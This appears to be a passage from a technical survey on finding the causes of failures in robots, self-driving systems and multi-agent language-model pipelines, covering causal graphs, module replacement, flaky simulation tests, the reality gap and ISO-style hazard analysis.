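ROCAS also needs a system with separate modules. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering, ROCAS can still find the object that triggered an accident, but there are no modules or module settings to search.

### How a confounder can mislead an engineer

ROCAS investigates one accident at a time. An engineer with records of hundreds of runs may instead want to know which settings make failures common. Comparing the success rates for different values of each setting can give the wrong answer if there is a confounder, which is another factor that influenced both the setting and the outcome.

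Suppose operators run a robot at low speed mostly in cluttered rooms and at high speed mostly in open ones. These invented figures show the results of 200 missions:

| Room | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 of 20 succeed (100%) | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) |
| Cluttered | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) |
| Both | 68 of 100 succeed (68%) | 80 of 100 succeed (80%) |

Low speed has a higher success rate than high speed in both kinds of room. High speed's success rate is 12 percentage points higher in the bottom row only because the operators mostly used high speed where missions were easy.

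The average causal effect is the difference in the average outcome if someone set the speed for every mission, whatever the room. Half of the missions took place in each kind of room, so the expected success rates are:

Low speed: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

High speed: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

Switching from low to high speed therefore has an average causal effect of −15 percentage points. Researchers write the first result as E[success | do(speed = low)], where "do" means that someone sets the speed rather than observing it. The calculation works only if the engineer recorded the type of room and no other confounder, such as a worn battery, is involved.

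Hossen and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. Missions in which the robot's path planner failed more often were more likely to succeed. After they accounted for how costly the obstacles along the route were, more planner failures went with fewer successes, as one would expect.

### CARE learns a graph of causes

CARE (Causal Robotics Debugging) is designed to find such relationships automatically. It uses three layers of variables: settings, such as the sensor's frequency; intermediate measurements, such as the distance travelled; and final outcomes, such as energy use and mission success. It is meant to produce a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second.

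CARE first connects every pair of variables, then removes the connections that engineers know to be impossible. For example, one setting cannot cause another, and energy use at the end of a mission cannot cause a setting chosen at the start.

CARE then uses statistical tests to remove more connections. Suppose a setting affects energy use only by making the robot take a longer route. Among missions with the same route length, the setting and energy use are unrelated, so CARE removes the direct connection between them and keeps the path through route length. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference runs these tests and works out the direction of some connections.

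Other arrows remain ambiguous because the data fit more than one direction or a hidden common cause. CARE resolves them by choosing the simplest explanation. If a hidden variable with little randomness could explain the association, CARE attributes the association to a hidden common cause. Otherwise, it picks the direction that needs less extra randomness to reproduce the data. This is a reasonable guess when data are scarce, but the simplest explanation can be wrong, and Hossen and colleagues acknowledge that a missing or incorrect arrow can make CARE identify the wrong cause.

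Finally, CARE traces every path from a setting to an outcome, estimates the average causal effect of each arrow, and ranks the paths by the average of these effects. The averaging is questionable. If changing a setting by one unit changes the distance by 10, and changing the distance by one unit changes the energy use by 0.1, the setting changes the energy use by 10 × 0.1 = 1. The average of the two effects is about 5, and it would change if the engineer measured distance in other units. The ranking is best used as a list of settings to try first.

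### Testing the ranking on robots

Hossen and colleagues trained CARE on 400 simulated missions in which a Husky, a wheeled robot, had to visit five locations while avoiding unknown obstacles and getting through narrow gaps. They then tested three entries from CARE's ranking, running 50 trials for each in which they varied two settings and left the others at their defaults. If the ranking is right, the outcome should vary most when they change the top-ranked settings. The table shows the variance of each outcome.

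| Robot and outcome | Rank 1 settings | Rank 3 settings | Rank 4 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Husky, energy | 24.3 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| Simulated Husky, mission success | 11.8 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Physical Husky, energy | 64.4 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| Physical Husky, mission success | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The order is right in every row. The differences in energy are large, and they hold on the physical robot even though CARE learned only from the simulator. For mission success, the top two entries are too close to tell apart with 50 trials each. The test was also easier than comparing all four entries, because it skipped the second one, whose scores were close to its neighbours'.

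These trials are real interventions, so they are better evidence than the graph alone. But they test general causality, and a very influential setting may have had a good value in the mission that failed.

To test diagnosis more directly, the researchers put together 20 faults, each with two to four known causes. Ten involved failed missions and ten involved very high energy use. CARE's diagnoses for the simulated Husky were 95% accurate. CARE was 27% more accurate than Cooperative Bug Isolation, an established method that relies on correlations. It wrongly identified a setting or measurement as a cause 13 times, compared with 116 for the older method.

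The accuracy figures probably overstate CARE's performance somewhat, because accuracy also counts every unrelated setting that a tool correctly leaves out. Since only a few settings cause each fault, even a tool that identified none of them could score well. The drop from 116 false alarms to 13 is more useful to an engineer, who would have to investigate each one.

It is less clear that removing confounding caused this improvement. Hossen and colleagues chose the settings at random in their training missions, so unlike the operators in the example, they did not favor certain settings in easier conditions. Simply comparing success rates would therefore have given a fair estimate of each setting's effect. Confounding could still affect intermediate measurements, such as planner failures, because nobody sets these directly. CARE may also have benefited from having impossible connections ruled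 out in advance.

The graph from the simulated Husky also worked reasonably well for diagnosing a physical Turtlebot 3, a much smaller robot. Accuracy was 8% lower than on the Husky, precision 4% lower and recall 6% lower. The errors shrank as the researchers added data from the Turtlebot. Both robots use ROS navigation software, so the result does not show that a graph would transfer to a robot with different software. Applying CARE to the Turtlebot took about 8 to 12 hours.

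*Counterfactual-Based Root Cause Analysis for Misconfigurations in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Fang, Tang and Liu, 2025) partly combines the two approaches. Its method, CF-RCA, learns a causal model from many runs, as CARE does, then uses it to estimate how much each setting contributed to a violation and reports the one with the largest effect. In 12,926 scenarios in the MetaDrive simulator, it identified the responsible setting with 98.3% accuracy. Because CF-RCA reports only one setting, it suits violations with one main cause but would give an incomplete answer for faults like those in the CARE study, which had at least two.

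### Replacing a module with a perfect one

Changing settings cannot reveal a fault that no setting controls, such as an object detector that misses pedestrians. An engineer can instead replace the whole module with one that makes no mistakes and see whether the failure goes away.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.2 seconds before it hit her, but it classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross its path. The first error occurred in perception, but an engineer might also blame the prediction module for depending so heavily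 on the classification, or the planner for not handling pedestrians outside a crossing.

A simulator can supply perfect versions of most modules because it already has the correct data. Perfect perception receives the true position and type of every object, perfect prediction receives the scripted paths of other road users, and perfect localisation receives the car's true position. For perfect control, the simulator moves the car exactly along its planned path.

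Planning is the exception, since nobody has a perfect planner. DVCA, a tool built by Wan and colleagues, therefore replaces all the other modules at once. If the violation still occurs, DVCA attributes it to planning. If not, it replaces the other modules one at a time, starting with perception, and attributes the violation to the first one whose replacement prevents it.

DVCA then looks for the output that led to the violation. Each Apollo module produces at least ten outputs a second, or at least 600 in a one-minute test. To find the last moment at which correct outputs would still have prevented the violation, DVCA switches to the perfect module partway through the test and repeatedly halves the range of possible switching moments. For planning, it instead reports the first planned path that breaks a driving rule, because by the last moment even a perfect planner might have no safe option.

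Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on eight real bugs in Apollo, and it identified the right module and output each time. Seven of the eight bugs were in planning, so a tool that always picked planning would have found the right module for those seven. The 39 faults they injected are more informative because they cover all five modules. DVCA found the right module for all of them and the right output for all but one. In that case, the rerun did not pass through quite the same positions and speeds as the original, so the tool picked an output less than a second away from the faulty one.

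The real planning bugs took two to four minutes each and the perception bug took 17. Team members who already knew the software typically needed half a day or a day to understand one recording.

A successful replacement does not prove that the module contained the original mistake. In the fatal collision, perfect perception would have kept track of the pedestrian, but perfect prediction would also have given the planner her true path, despite the wrong classifications. Either replacement might have prevented the crash, and DVCA would blame perception because it tries perception first. DVCA blames planning by elimination, so it can also blame a planner that could not have prevented the crash. This happens if a truck hits the stationary car from behind, because no replacement will prevent that collision.

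### From a module to a line of code

For one of the eight bugs, module replacement and ROCAS led to the same setting. Apollo stopped in front of two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. DVCA traced the failure to a single planned path, and Wan and colleagues compared the code that produced it with the code that produced an acceptable path in a similar test. Only 53 of about 400,000 lines had run exclusively in the failing case. They included the check for whether the car had enough room to pass, which depends on a setting called obstacle_lat_buffer. ROCAS found this setting, the sideways buffer in the earlier table, by changing its value.

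Such comparisons rarely help with a whole driving test, but this one worked because DVCA had first reduced the failure to one run of one module.

### When several modules fail at once

DVCA has trouble when two modules are faulty and either fault alone is enough to cause the failure. The failure still happens if only one fault is removed, so neither module looks responsible.

In perception systems that combine several sensors, a failure commonly requires several components to fail together. Autoware can detect an object through three branches: a neural network that processes lidar data, an algorithm that groups nearby lidar points into objects, and a network that processes camera images. If one branch misses an object, another may still find it, so Autoware usually misses an object only when all three branches do.

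*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Autoware did not detect a truck. The neural network in the lidar branch missed it. In the other branch, the grouping algorithm got the truck's outline wrong, and the next module rejected it because the maximum size for trucks was set too low. An engineer could get Autoware to detect the truck by correcting either the neural network alone or both of the other modules. These two sets are necessary explanations made up of modules instead of obstacles.

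Their method, IRCA, finds such a set in two stages. At each point where branches merge, it replaces the output of the shortest branch with the correct answer. If the merged result becomes correct, IRCA keeps that branch and ignores the others; otherwise, it rules that branch out.

IRCA then searches for the faulty modules within the remaining branch. Suppose the branch has four modules, A, B, C and D, of which A and D are faulty. IRCA corrects the outputs of A and B. The object is still missing from the final result, so C or D must be faulty, and further tests identify D. IRCA cannot tell from the final result whether A or B is also faulty, because D makes that result wrong either way. It therefore checks the output of B directly, finds that it is wrong, and traces the error to A.

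The researchers compared IRCA with DVCA and two other methods, AID and RCD. AID assumes a single root cause, and RCD comes from fault diagnosis in cloud computing. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Faults | IRCA | DVCA | AID | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults reported by Autoware users | 95.4% | 67.2% | 75.0% | 47.2% |
| One injected fault | 96.7% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Two injected faults | 88.6% | 57.3% | 63.6% | 59.6% |

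All four methods do well with one fault. When there are two, DVCA and AID find at most one, so their recall cannot exceed 50%. DVCA was not designed for this task, but the limitation matters because real perception failures often had several causes. IRCA took only slightly longer, averaging 4.7 minutes for the real faults compared with 3.6 for DVCA.

The score for real faults counts an answer as correct if it matches any one set of modules whose repair would fix the failure. In the pipeline that combines cameras and lidar, IRCA's score falls from 97.5% to 78.3% if it has to find the faulty modules in all the branches. Repairing one set makes the missing object reappear, but the other branches stay broken, so the system has no backup. An engineer who cares about redundancy can repair the first branch, switch it off, and run the analysis again to look for faults in the others.

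Wang and colleagues also drove a test car around a small community and recorded two failures. The car did not detect a pedestrian 13 metres ahead who was standing close to a parked car, or a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. IRCA traced the first failure to the algorithm that groups lidar points. When the researchers replaced that algorithm's output with the correct output, the car detected the pedestrian. They had no simulator to supply correct outputs for a real road, so they relied on what people at the scene had seen and on recorded logs.

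Replacing perception's output with correct data can also show that perception did not cause a failure. In another Autoware failure, the car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle, and it still stopped when perception was correct. The planning module read raw lidar points as well as the list of detected objects, so it reacted to the ramp even when perception correctly left the ramp off the list.

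IRCA does not handle faults that cause a failure only in combination. Wang and colleagues found none in Autoware's bug reports, but such faults may be harder to notice and therefore less likely to be reported.

### Failures of language-model agents

When several language-model agents work on a task together and produce a wrong answer, the fault may lie in a prompt, a tool that returned bad data, the state of the environment (such as a web page that has changed), or one agent's action at a particular step. Prompts and tools are like settings, an agent is like a module, and a step is like one of that module's outputs.

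Benchmarks for this task, known as failure attribution, focus on identifying the agent and step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. DVCA instead looks for the last chance to prevent a violation. Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step, because an agent may act many times and a method can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

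*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 records of failed tasks. When a language model read a whole record at once, it named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases but the right step in at most 14%. Reading one step at a time raised the best step accuracy to about 26% but lowered agent accuracy to between 26% and 35%. Even 26% is modest, because picking a step at random would be right 19% of the time on one part of the benchmark, where the records are short.

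These results are from May 2025, and current models may do considerably better, but published comparisons can use older models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o, released in 2024, for most of its tests. It also withholds the correct answer to the task, because engineers investigating a real failure often do not have it.

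The labels are another source of uncertainty. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), experts labelled the Who&When records by discussing them until they agreed. A high score therefore means agreement with experts who read the record, which is weaker evidence than showing that a different action at that step would have saved the task. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark that *BLADE* (2026) uses, includes failures that researchers caused by injecting an error, so its location is known. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a more lenient score that accepts a step close to the labelled one, which makes sense if an engineer will read the surrounding steps anyway.

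Replaying a task with one step changed would be a more direct test, much like replacing a module's output. AgenTracer, one of the methods compared in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, is a small language model trained on such replays to attribute failures. It remains unclear how much either this training or replaying the failure under investigation improves attribution. Replays are also harder to interpret for agents than for a simulated car. A language model may act differently each time it runs, and a live website may have changed since the failure, so a single successful rerun could be luck. An engineer would have to rerun the task several times both with and without the change and compare the success rates.

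## Checking that a proposed cause is real

Suppose a tool identifies an obstacle as the cause of a crash, and the simulated car finishes the track after an engineer removes the obstacle. The obstacle may still be irrelevant. The car might have finished that run even with the obstacle in place, or the crash might never happen outside the simulator.

If the proposed cause is real, three things should be true:

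- **Prediction:** new tests that contain the cause fail more often than tests without it.
- **Intervention:** the failure rate changes when the engineer varies the cause and holds everything else fixed.
- **Transfer:** the effect also appears in the real system.

Most of the rules that SEDE learned for driver-monitoring networks predicted failures in new simulated images. But a rule about snow can predict failures well even if the grey light that comes with it causes them, so prediction alone is weak evidence of a cause. CARE's ranking of robot settings has better support, because Hossen and colleagues varied the settings directly and found the same order on a physical robot.

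### The same scene can pass and fail

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another, although nobody has changed the test or the system. Amini and colleagues ran random driving tests ten times each in five setups (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators*, 2023). Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin did the same in two more setups (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

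| Simulator and driving system | Flaky tests | What had to differ between runs |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1% | Pass or fail |
| CARLA, Pylot | 6% | Pass or fail |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 16% | Pass or fail |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | Pass or fail |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, road with traffic | 74% | Pass or fail |
| CARLA, TransFuser++ | 43.6% | Number of violations |
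| MetaDrive, built-in driver | 0.3% | Number of violations |

The pass-or-fail figures are for the flakiest safety requirement in each setup. The last two rows use a broader definition of flakiness, under which a test that always fails still counts as flaky if the car commits one violation on some runs and two on others.

The two BeamNG rows suggest that traffic makes flakiness much worse. In CARLA, Osikowicz and colleagues found that repeated runs of almost every scenario diverged within the first few simulation steps, probably because the simulator did not set up the scene identically each time. These small differences then grew. In one scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead of the tested car and cut in, causing a severe collision. In other runs, the other car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision.

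Some variation between test runs has nothing to do with driving. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found eight in which the car suddenly began to spin around and one in which the streets disappeared. If the streets disappear in the original run but not in the rerun, the engineer may wrongly attribute the different outcome to whatever changed between the runs.

One response to flaky tests is to discard them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and excludes them from its dataset. This makes the data cleaner, but it ignores the problem in a car that crashes on only some runs.

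Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, reran 658 tests in which the Apollo driving system had collided. Each of nine reruns reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 collisions, or 72%, recurred every time. Each rerun reproduced about half to two thirds of the other 187. For those collisions, a single rerun after a change gives very little evidence of whether the change had an effect.

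### How many reruns a claim needs

Suppose a scene fails 60% of the time whether or not a certain obstacle is present. The engineer sees a crash, removes the obstacle and runs the scene once more. The car has a 40% chance of passing, and if it passes, the engineer wrongly blames the obstacle. If the scene has 15 irrelevant obstacles and the engineer tests each one this way, about six will look like causes.

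Repetition makes this mistake much less likely. If the obstacle is irrelevant, the chance of ten passes in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The number of passes an engineer needs depends on how often the original scene fails:

| Failure rate of the original scene | Chance that one pass is luck | Passes in a row for a 5% risk of false blame | Passes in a row for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
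| 60% | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 90 |

These numbers are for a single suspected cause. With 15 irrelevant obstacles and a rule that requires four passes, the chance of blaming at least one of them is about 32%. A search that tries hundreds of combinations needs an even stricter rule.

The engineer also has to rerun the original scene, because one crash is poor evidence of how often the scene fails. Some scenes that engineers investigate after a failure usually pass. One of the Apollo scenarios passed in 16 of 20 runs. After almost any change to such a scene, the next run will probably pass.

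Requiring an unbroken series of passes can reject a real cause that explains only some of the failures. If removing an obstacle cuts the failure rate from 60% to 10%, ten runs will all pass only 35% of the time. It is better to compare the failure rates with and without the obstacle. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 30% at the 5% significance level requires about 42 runs with the obstacle and 42 without it. A drop from 60% to 50% requires about 390 of each. The Pylot tests took 5.6 minutes per run, so even 84 runs would take nearly eight hours.

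Engineers can save time by using a few runs to discard unlikely causes and many runs to confirm the one that remains. Valle and colleagues use a similar approach to shorten flaky tests. Their algorithm first groups the failures from repeated runs by type and selects the most common type. Its faster versions then accept cuts to the test provisionally, check them later with repeated runs, and undo them if the selected failure no longer occurs often enough or looks different.

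Confirming that a rare failure is gone takes far more runs. If a failure has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies this formula to ordinary software tests, but it also holds for driving. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 runs and a 63% chance in 1,000.

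### Removing the randomness

Huai and colleagues avoid most of this repetition for planning failures. Apollo's planning module gives the same output for the same input, but the timing of its inputs varies slightly between full simulations. DeFT reconstructs each input from recorded messages and runs the module alone. It reproduced the faulty planned path for all 658 collisions on every rerun.

An engineer could delete an obstacle from such an input and see from one run whether the planned path changes. That run tests only one planning decision, so it does not show whether the car would have crashed a few seconds later. If perception put the obstacle in the wrong place, the replay will repeat that error.

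A deterministic simulator removes random variation between runs, but small changes to the scene can still change the outcome. MetaDrive, which Yaacov and colleagues used for some of their obstacle experiments, is nearly deterministic, yet if a car only just hits an obstacle, almost any change to the scene may shift its path enough to miss. The engineer can check for this by making a few small changes that should not matter. If those also prevent the crash, then avoiding it by removing one particular obstacle is much weaker evidence that the obstacle was the cause.

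Flakiness probably does less harm to rules learned from many tests, because a few wrong verdicts among hundreds have little effect. Aliashrafi Jodat's finding that learned explanations stay stable is consistent with this. However, that finding is based mainly on the explanations' accuracy across ten reruns of the same tests, and two rules can be equally accurate but include different factors.

### Causes that exist only in the simulator

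In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small car on indoor tracks and repeated the tests in a simulator. They also tested the real car in two intermediate setups, one that gave it simulated sensor data and another, which they call mixed reality, that added virtual objects to its real sensor data.

The tests covered a single network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar. The table shows how many runs failed.

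| System and test | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

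With hard obstacles, the network drove off the track in every simulated run but never with the real car. An engineer working only in the simulator might find an obstacle whose removal prevents this failure. That explanation would be correct for the simulator, but the real car doesn't fail this way. In the intermediate setups, the failure remained when the real car received simulated images and disappeared when it received real ones. The simulated images therefore caused the failure, probably because they were too unfamiliar to a network trained on real images.

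The modular system had the reverse problem, failing on half of its real runs but never in the simulator. To find out why, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then passed all eight runs, so they concluded that perception was responsible. This is a good intervention, but eight runs are few. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for four failures in eight runs against none in eight.

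The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one, with a left-turn radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. A cause found in simulation may therefore apply to the real car but with a different threshold, such as the speed above which the car leaves its lane. The experiment used one small indoor car, so it shows how transfer can fail but not how often it fails for full-size vehicles.

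There is little evidence on whether failures in simulation have the same causes as failures in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates. Many of the others compare images or trajectories, but a simulator can produce realistic images and still make a car fail for reasons that would not apply in reality.

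### Checking a failure in another simulator

Running a scene in a second simulator is cheaper than driving a real car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that a result is more trustworthy if two simulators agree on it. The simulators could still share a flaw, such as unrealistic pedestrians.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran each of 592 scenarios in both a fast simulator and a more detailed one. The fast simulators give the driving system the true positions of obstacles and simplify how the car moves. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

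Nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios that passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% for one system and 4% for the other failed in both. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the fast simulators raised false alarms more often than they missed failures, although its text says the opposite.

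SimFusion learns to predict from a scenario's settings whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. It uses the fast one when agreement seems likely and the detailed one otherwise. In the same time, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing only in the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It also missed some failures. Among sampled tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for an emergency-braking scenario, and 16% failed for FrenetiX.

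An engineer could use the fast simulator to screen possible causes and the detailed one to confirm them. This works only if the failure occurs in both. If it disappears in the fast simulator, faulty perception is a plausible cause, but the car also moves differently there, which could explain the change. Even a cause confirmed in the detailed simulator may not hold on the road, because that simulator may also differ from real driving.

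### Scoring a method when nobody knows the true cause

To measure how often a method finds the right cause, researchers need failures whose causes they already know. Many therefore introduce the causes themselves, by blurring images or injecting a fault into a module. Others select past failures that experts have explained.

Planting causes favours those that are easy to name and introduce. A researcher can add blur to a thousand images, but would have to think of an unusual mixture of glare, posture and clothing before planting it. Selecting failures that have already been explained has a similar effect, because the most confusing ones may never have been explained.

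The choice can decide which method wins. HUDD's heatmaps, for example, did poorly on planted problems but well on failures the networks already had.

Labels from earlier studies may also be unreliable. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) used new hardware to rerun 137 tests that a large study had labelled as flaky. Only 62 were flaky this time, and 61 of the other 75 passed every time in up to 100 runs. A tool that identified exactly those 62 flaky tests would have a recall of only 45% against the old labels.

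Researchers could reduce this problem by reproducing each failure, and the effect of its supposed cause, before scoring any method. Reporting planted and natural failures separately would also help.

### Several causes, or one that nobody recorded

As with faulty modules, changing one factor at a time can make important causes look minor. Suppose a gaze-detection network receives dark images of eyes that look along the border between two classes. These invented failure rates show what happens when an engineer changes each condition:

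| | Gaze on a class border | Gaze well inside a class |
|---|---|---|
| Dark image | 90% | 80% |
| Bright image | 70% | 5% |

Brightening the images alone lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points, and moving the gaze alone lowers it by 10, but doing both lowers it by 85. Testing all four combinations reveals this interaction, but each combination needs enough runs of its own.

Some failures need two conditions together, such as a turned head and a shadow. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible. It makes no sense to say that each caused 50% of the failure.

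No method can identify a factor that nobody recorded. In field data, such a factor may also be a confounder that makes a harmless setting appear to cause failures. Interventions protect against this if they change only what the engineer intends, which can be difficult. For example, removing a parked van from a scene also removes its shadow and reveals what was behind it. If the simulator allows it, the engineer can restore only the shadow and run the scene again.

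Flaky tests can help find unrecorded factors. Two runs of the same scene have the same recorded settings, so if one passes and the other fails, something unrecorded must differ. In the CARLA example, comparing the runs showed that the outcome depended on whether the other car was ahead or behind when it changed lanes. The simulator determined that position during the run, so a rule learned only from the scene's initial settings would not include it.

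### Whether explanations help engineers

A correct cause is useful only if it helps someone find or repair the fault. The user studies described earlier mostly tested people on easier tasks, such as naming what a group of images had in common. An engineer may do well at these tasks and still not know what to repair.

Debugging tools for ordinary software often rank pieces of code by how suspicious they are. Shaw and colleagues cite a study by Parnin and Orso, who found that these rankings often fell short in practice and did not always reduce repair time, partly because developers do not debug by working down a list. Parnin and Orso called for tools that help developers understand where a fault comes from.

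Measures such as "the faulty file is among the top three" rely on an engineer recognising the fault on seeing it. This may be optimistic. In the haulage-truck study at Volvo, the agents sometimes found the right code but gave no explanation that either expert accepted.

A more useful experiment would give engineers real failures, some with a tool's explanation and some without, and measure how long they take to make a working repair. It should also include some wrong explanations, because a convincing wrong explanation could slow an engineer down more than having none.

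## Using causes in hazard analysis and risk estimates

When a network misjudges where a driver is looking, the danger depends on what the rest of the car does with the wrong answer and how often real drivers meet the conditions that produce it. Safety engineers trace the consequences of such errors in a hazard analysis and estimate how often the errors lead to harm in a risk assessment.

### Hazard, severity, exposure and controllability

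A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the usual definition of risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Car makers break this down further. Under ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on faults in vehicle electronics, they rate each hazardous event on three scales:

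- Severity is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. For a drifting car, driving beside other traffic counts and standing in a car park does not.
- Controllability is how likely the driver or other people are to prevent the harm, for example by steering back.

Researchers who study triggering conditions use "exposure" slightly differently, to mean how often the condition itself occurs. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of estimating how likely a shadow is to cover part of the driver's face while the head is turned. A risk estimate needs the frequency of both the shadow, which makes the network fail, and the traffic, which makes that failure dangerous.

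### Where a triggering condition enters

ISO 26262 deals with faults that make a car behave differently than intended, and assumes that the car would be safe without them. But a camera can misread a scene when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards of this kind.

A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is ISO's term for a weakness in the system. The weakness is either a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, such as poor accuracy on dark images. Engineers may call it only a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The same caution should apply to a cluster or failure rule that a tool has just produced.

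Engineers who follow ISO 21448 first identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance by deriving a limit on accidents per kilometre from traffic statistics. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions that could lead to those hazards, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. Failure rules are most useful at this stage. Later the engineers test the known scenarios, estimate the risk from unknown ones, and keep watching for problems after the car is on sale.

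ISO published the current edition in June 2022 and now lists it as due for revision. ISO's 2026 working draft of the next edition entered its study stage on 3 July, an early step, so engineers will probably work with the 2022 edition for some time.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for a trained component, on the quality and completeness of its data, and on the evidence that a safety argument needs. In the low-light example, an engineer following ISO 21448 would examine the darkness, and one who also followed ISO/PAS 8800 would have a reason to examine the training set and find that it has too few dark images. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full standard, and ISO converts it into another kind of document or withdraws it within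 six years.

These documents do not settle how to assure a learned component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that guidance has progressed but that new standards, regulations and testing methods are still needed.

### From a shadow to a crash

ISO illustrates its terms with a car that can steer itself on motorways while the driver supervises and a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. The earlier gaze-detection rule, which combines a turned head with strong side light, fits this example.

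| Step | What happens | ISO's term |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The driver turns to talk to a passenger in strong side light | Triggering condition |
| Component's output | The network reports that the driver is looking at the road | Output insufficiency |
| System behaviour | The monitoring software gives no warning | Inability to detect and mitigate misuse |
| Hazard | The car steers wrongly and drifts towards the next lane | Hazard |
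| Harm | The car hits another vehicle and injures someone | Harm |

Something other than the shadow has to make the car drift, such as worn lane markings that the front camera misreads. In ISO's example, harm occurs only when the driver is inattentive, one condition stops the monitoring camera from detecting this, and another condition makes the car steer wrongly, all in the same scenario. An engineer who studied only the gaze network would miss the lane markings.

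The wrong gaze estimate also does not always lead to a missing warning. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a component's failure counts as a fault in the larger system, which may detect and correct the resulting error before it does damage. For example, the monitoring software might ignore an estimate that lasts only a fraction of a second.

### Adding the rule to a fault tree

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back through its possible causes. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below the gate occurs, while an OR gate requires only one.

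```
Car drifts out of its lane and the driver does not correct it
AND
 |- Car steers wrongly
 |- Driver is not watching the road
 |- Driver gets no warning
     OR
      |- Camera or warning device is broken
      |- Network misreads gaze: head turned, face in shadow
      |- Network misreads gaze: any other condition
```

The failure rule gives the shadow its own line in the tree. The engineer quantifies that line by multiplying the exposure to the condition by the network's failure rate when the condition is present.

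Estimating probabilities further up the tree is riskier. At an AND gate, engineers often multiply the probabilities of the events below it, which is correct only if the events are independent. These events are probably dependent, because drivers who are not watching the road have often turned their heads, which is half of the triggering condition. A low sun could also both cast the shadow on the driver's face and hide the lane markings from the front camera. If so, multiplying average probabilities would make the crash look rarer than it is.

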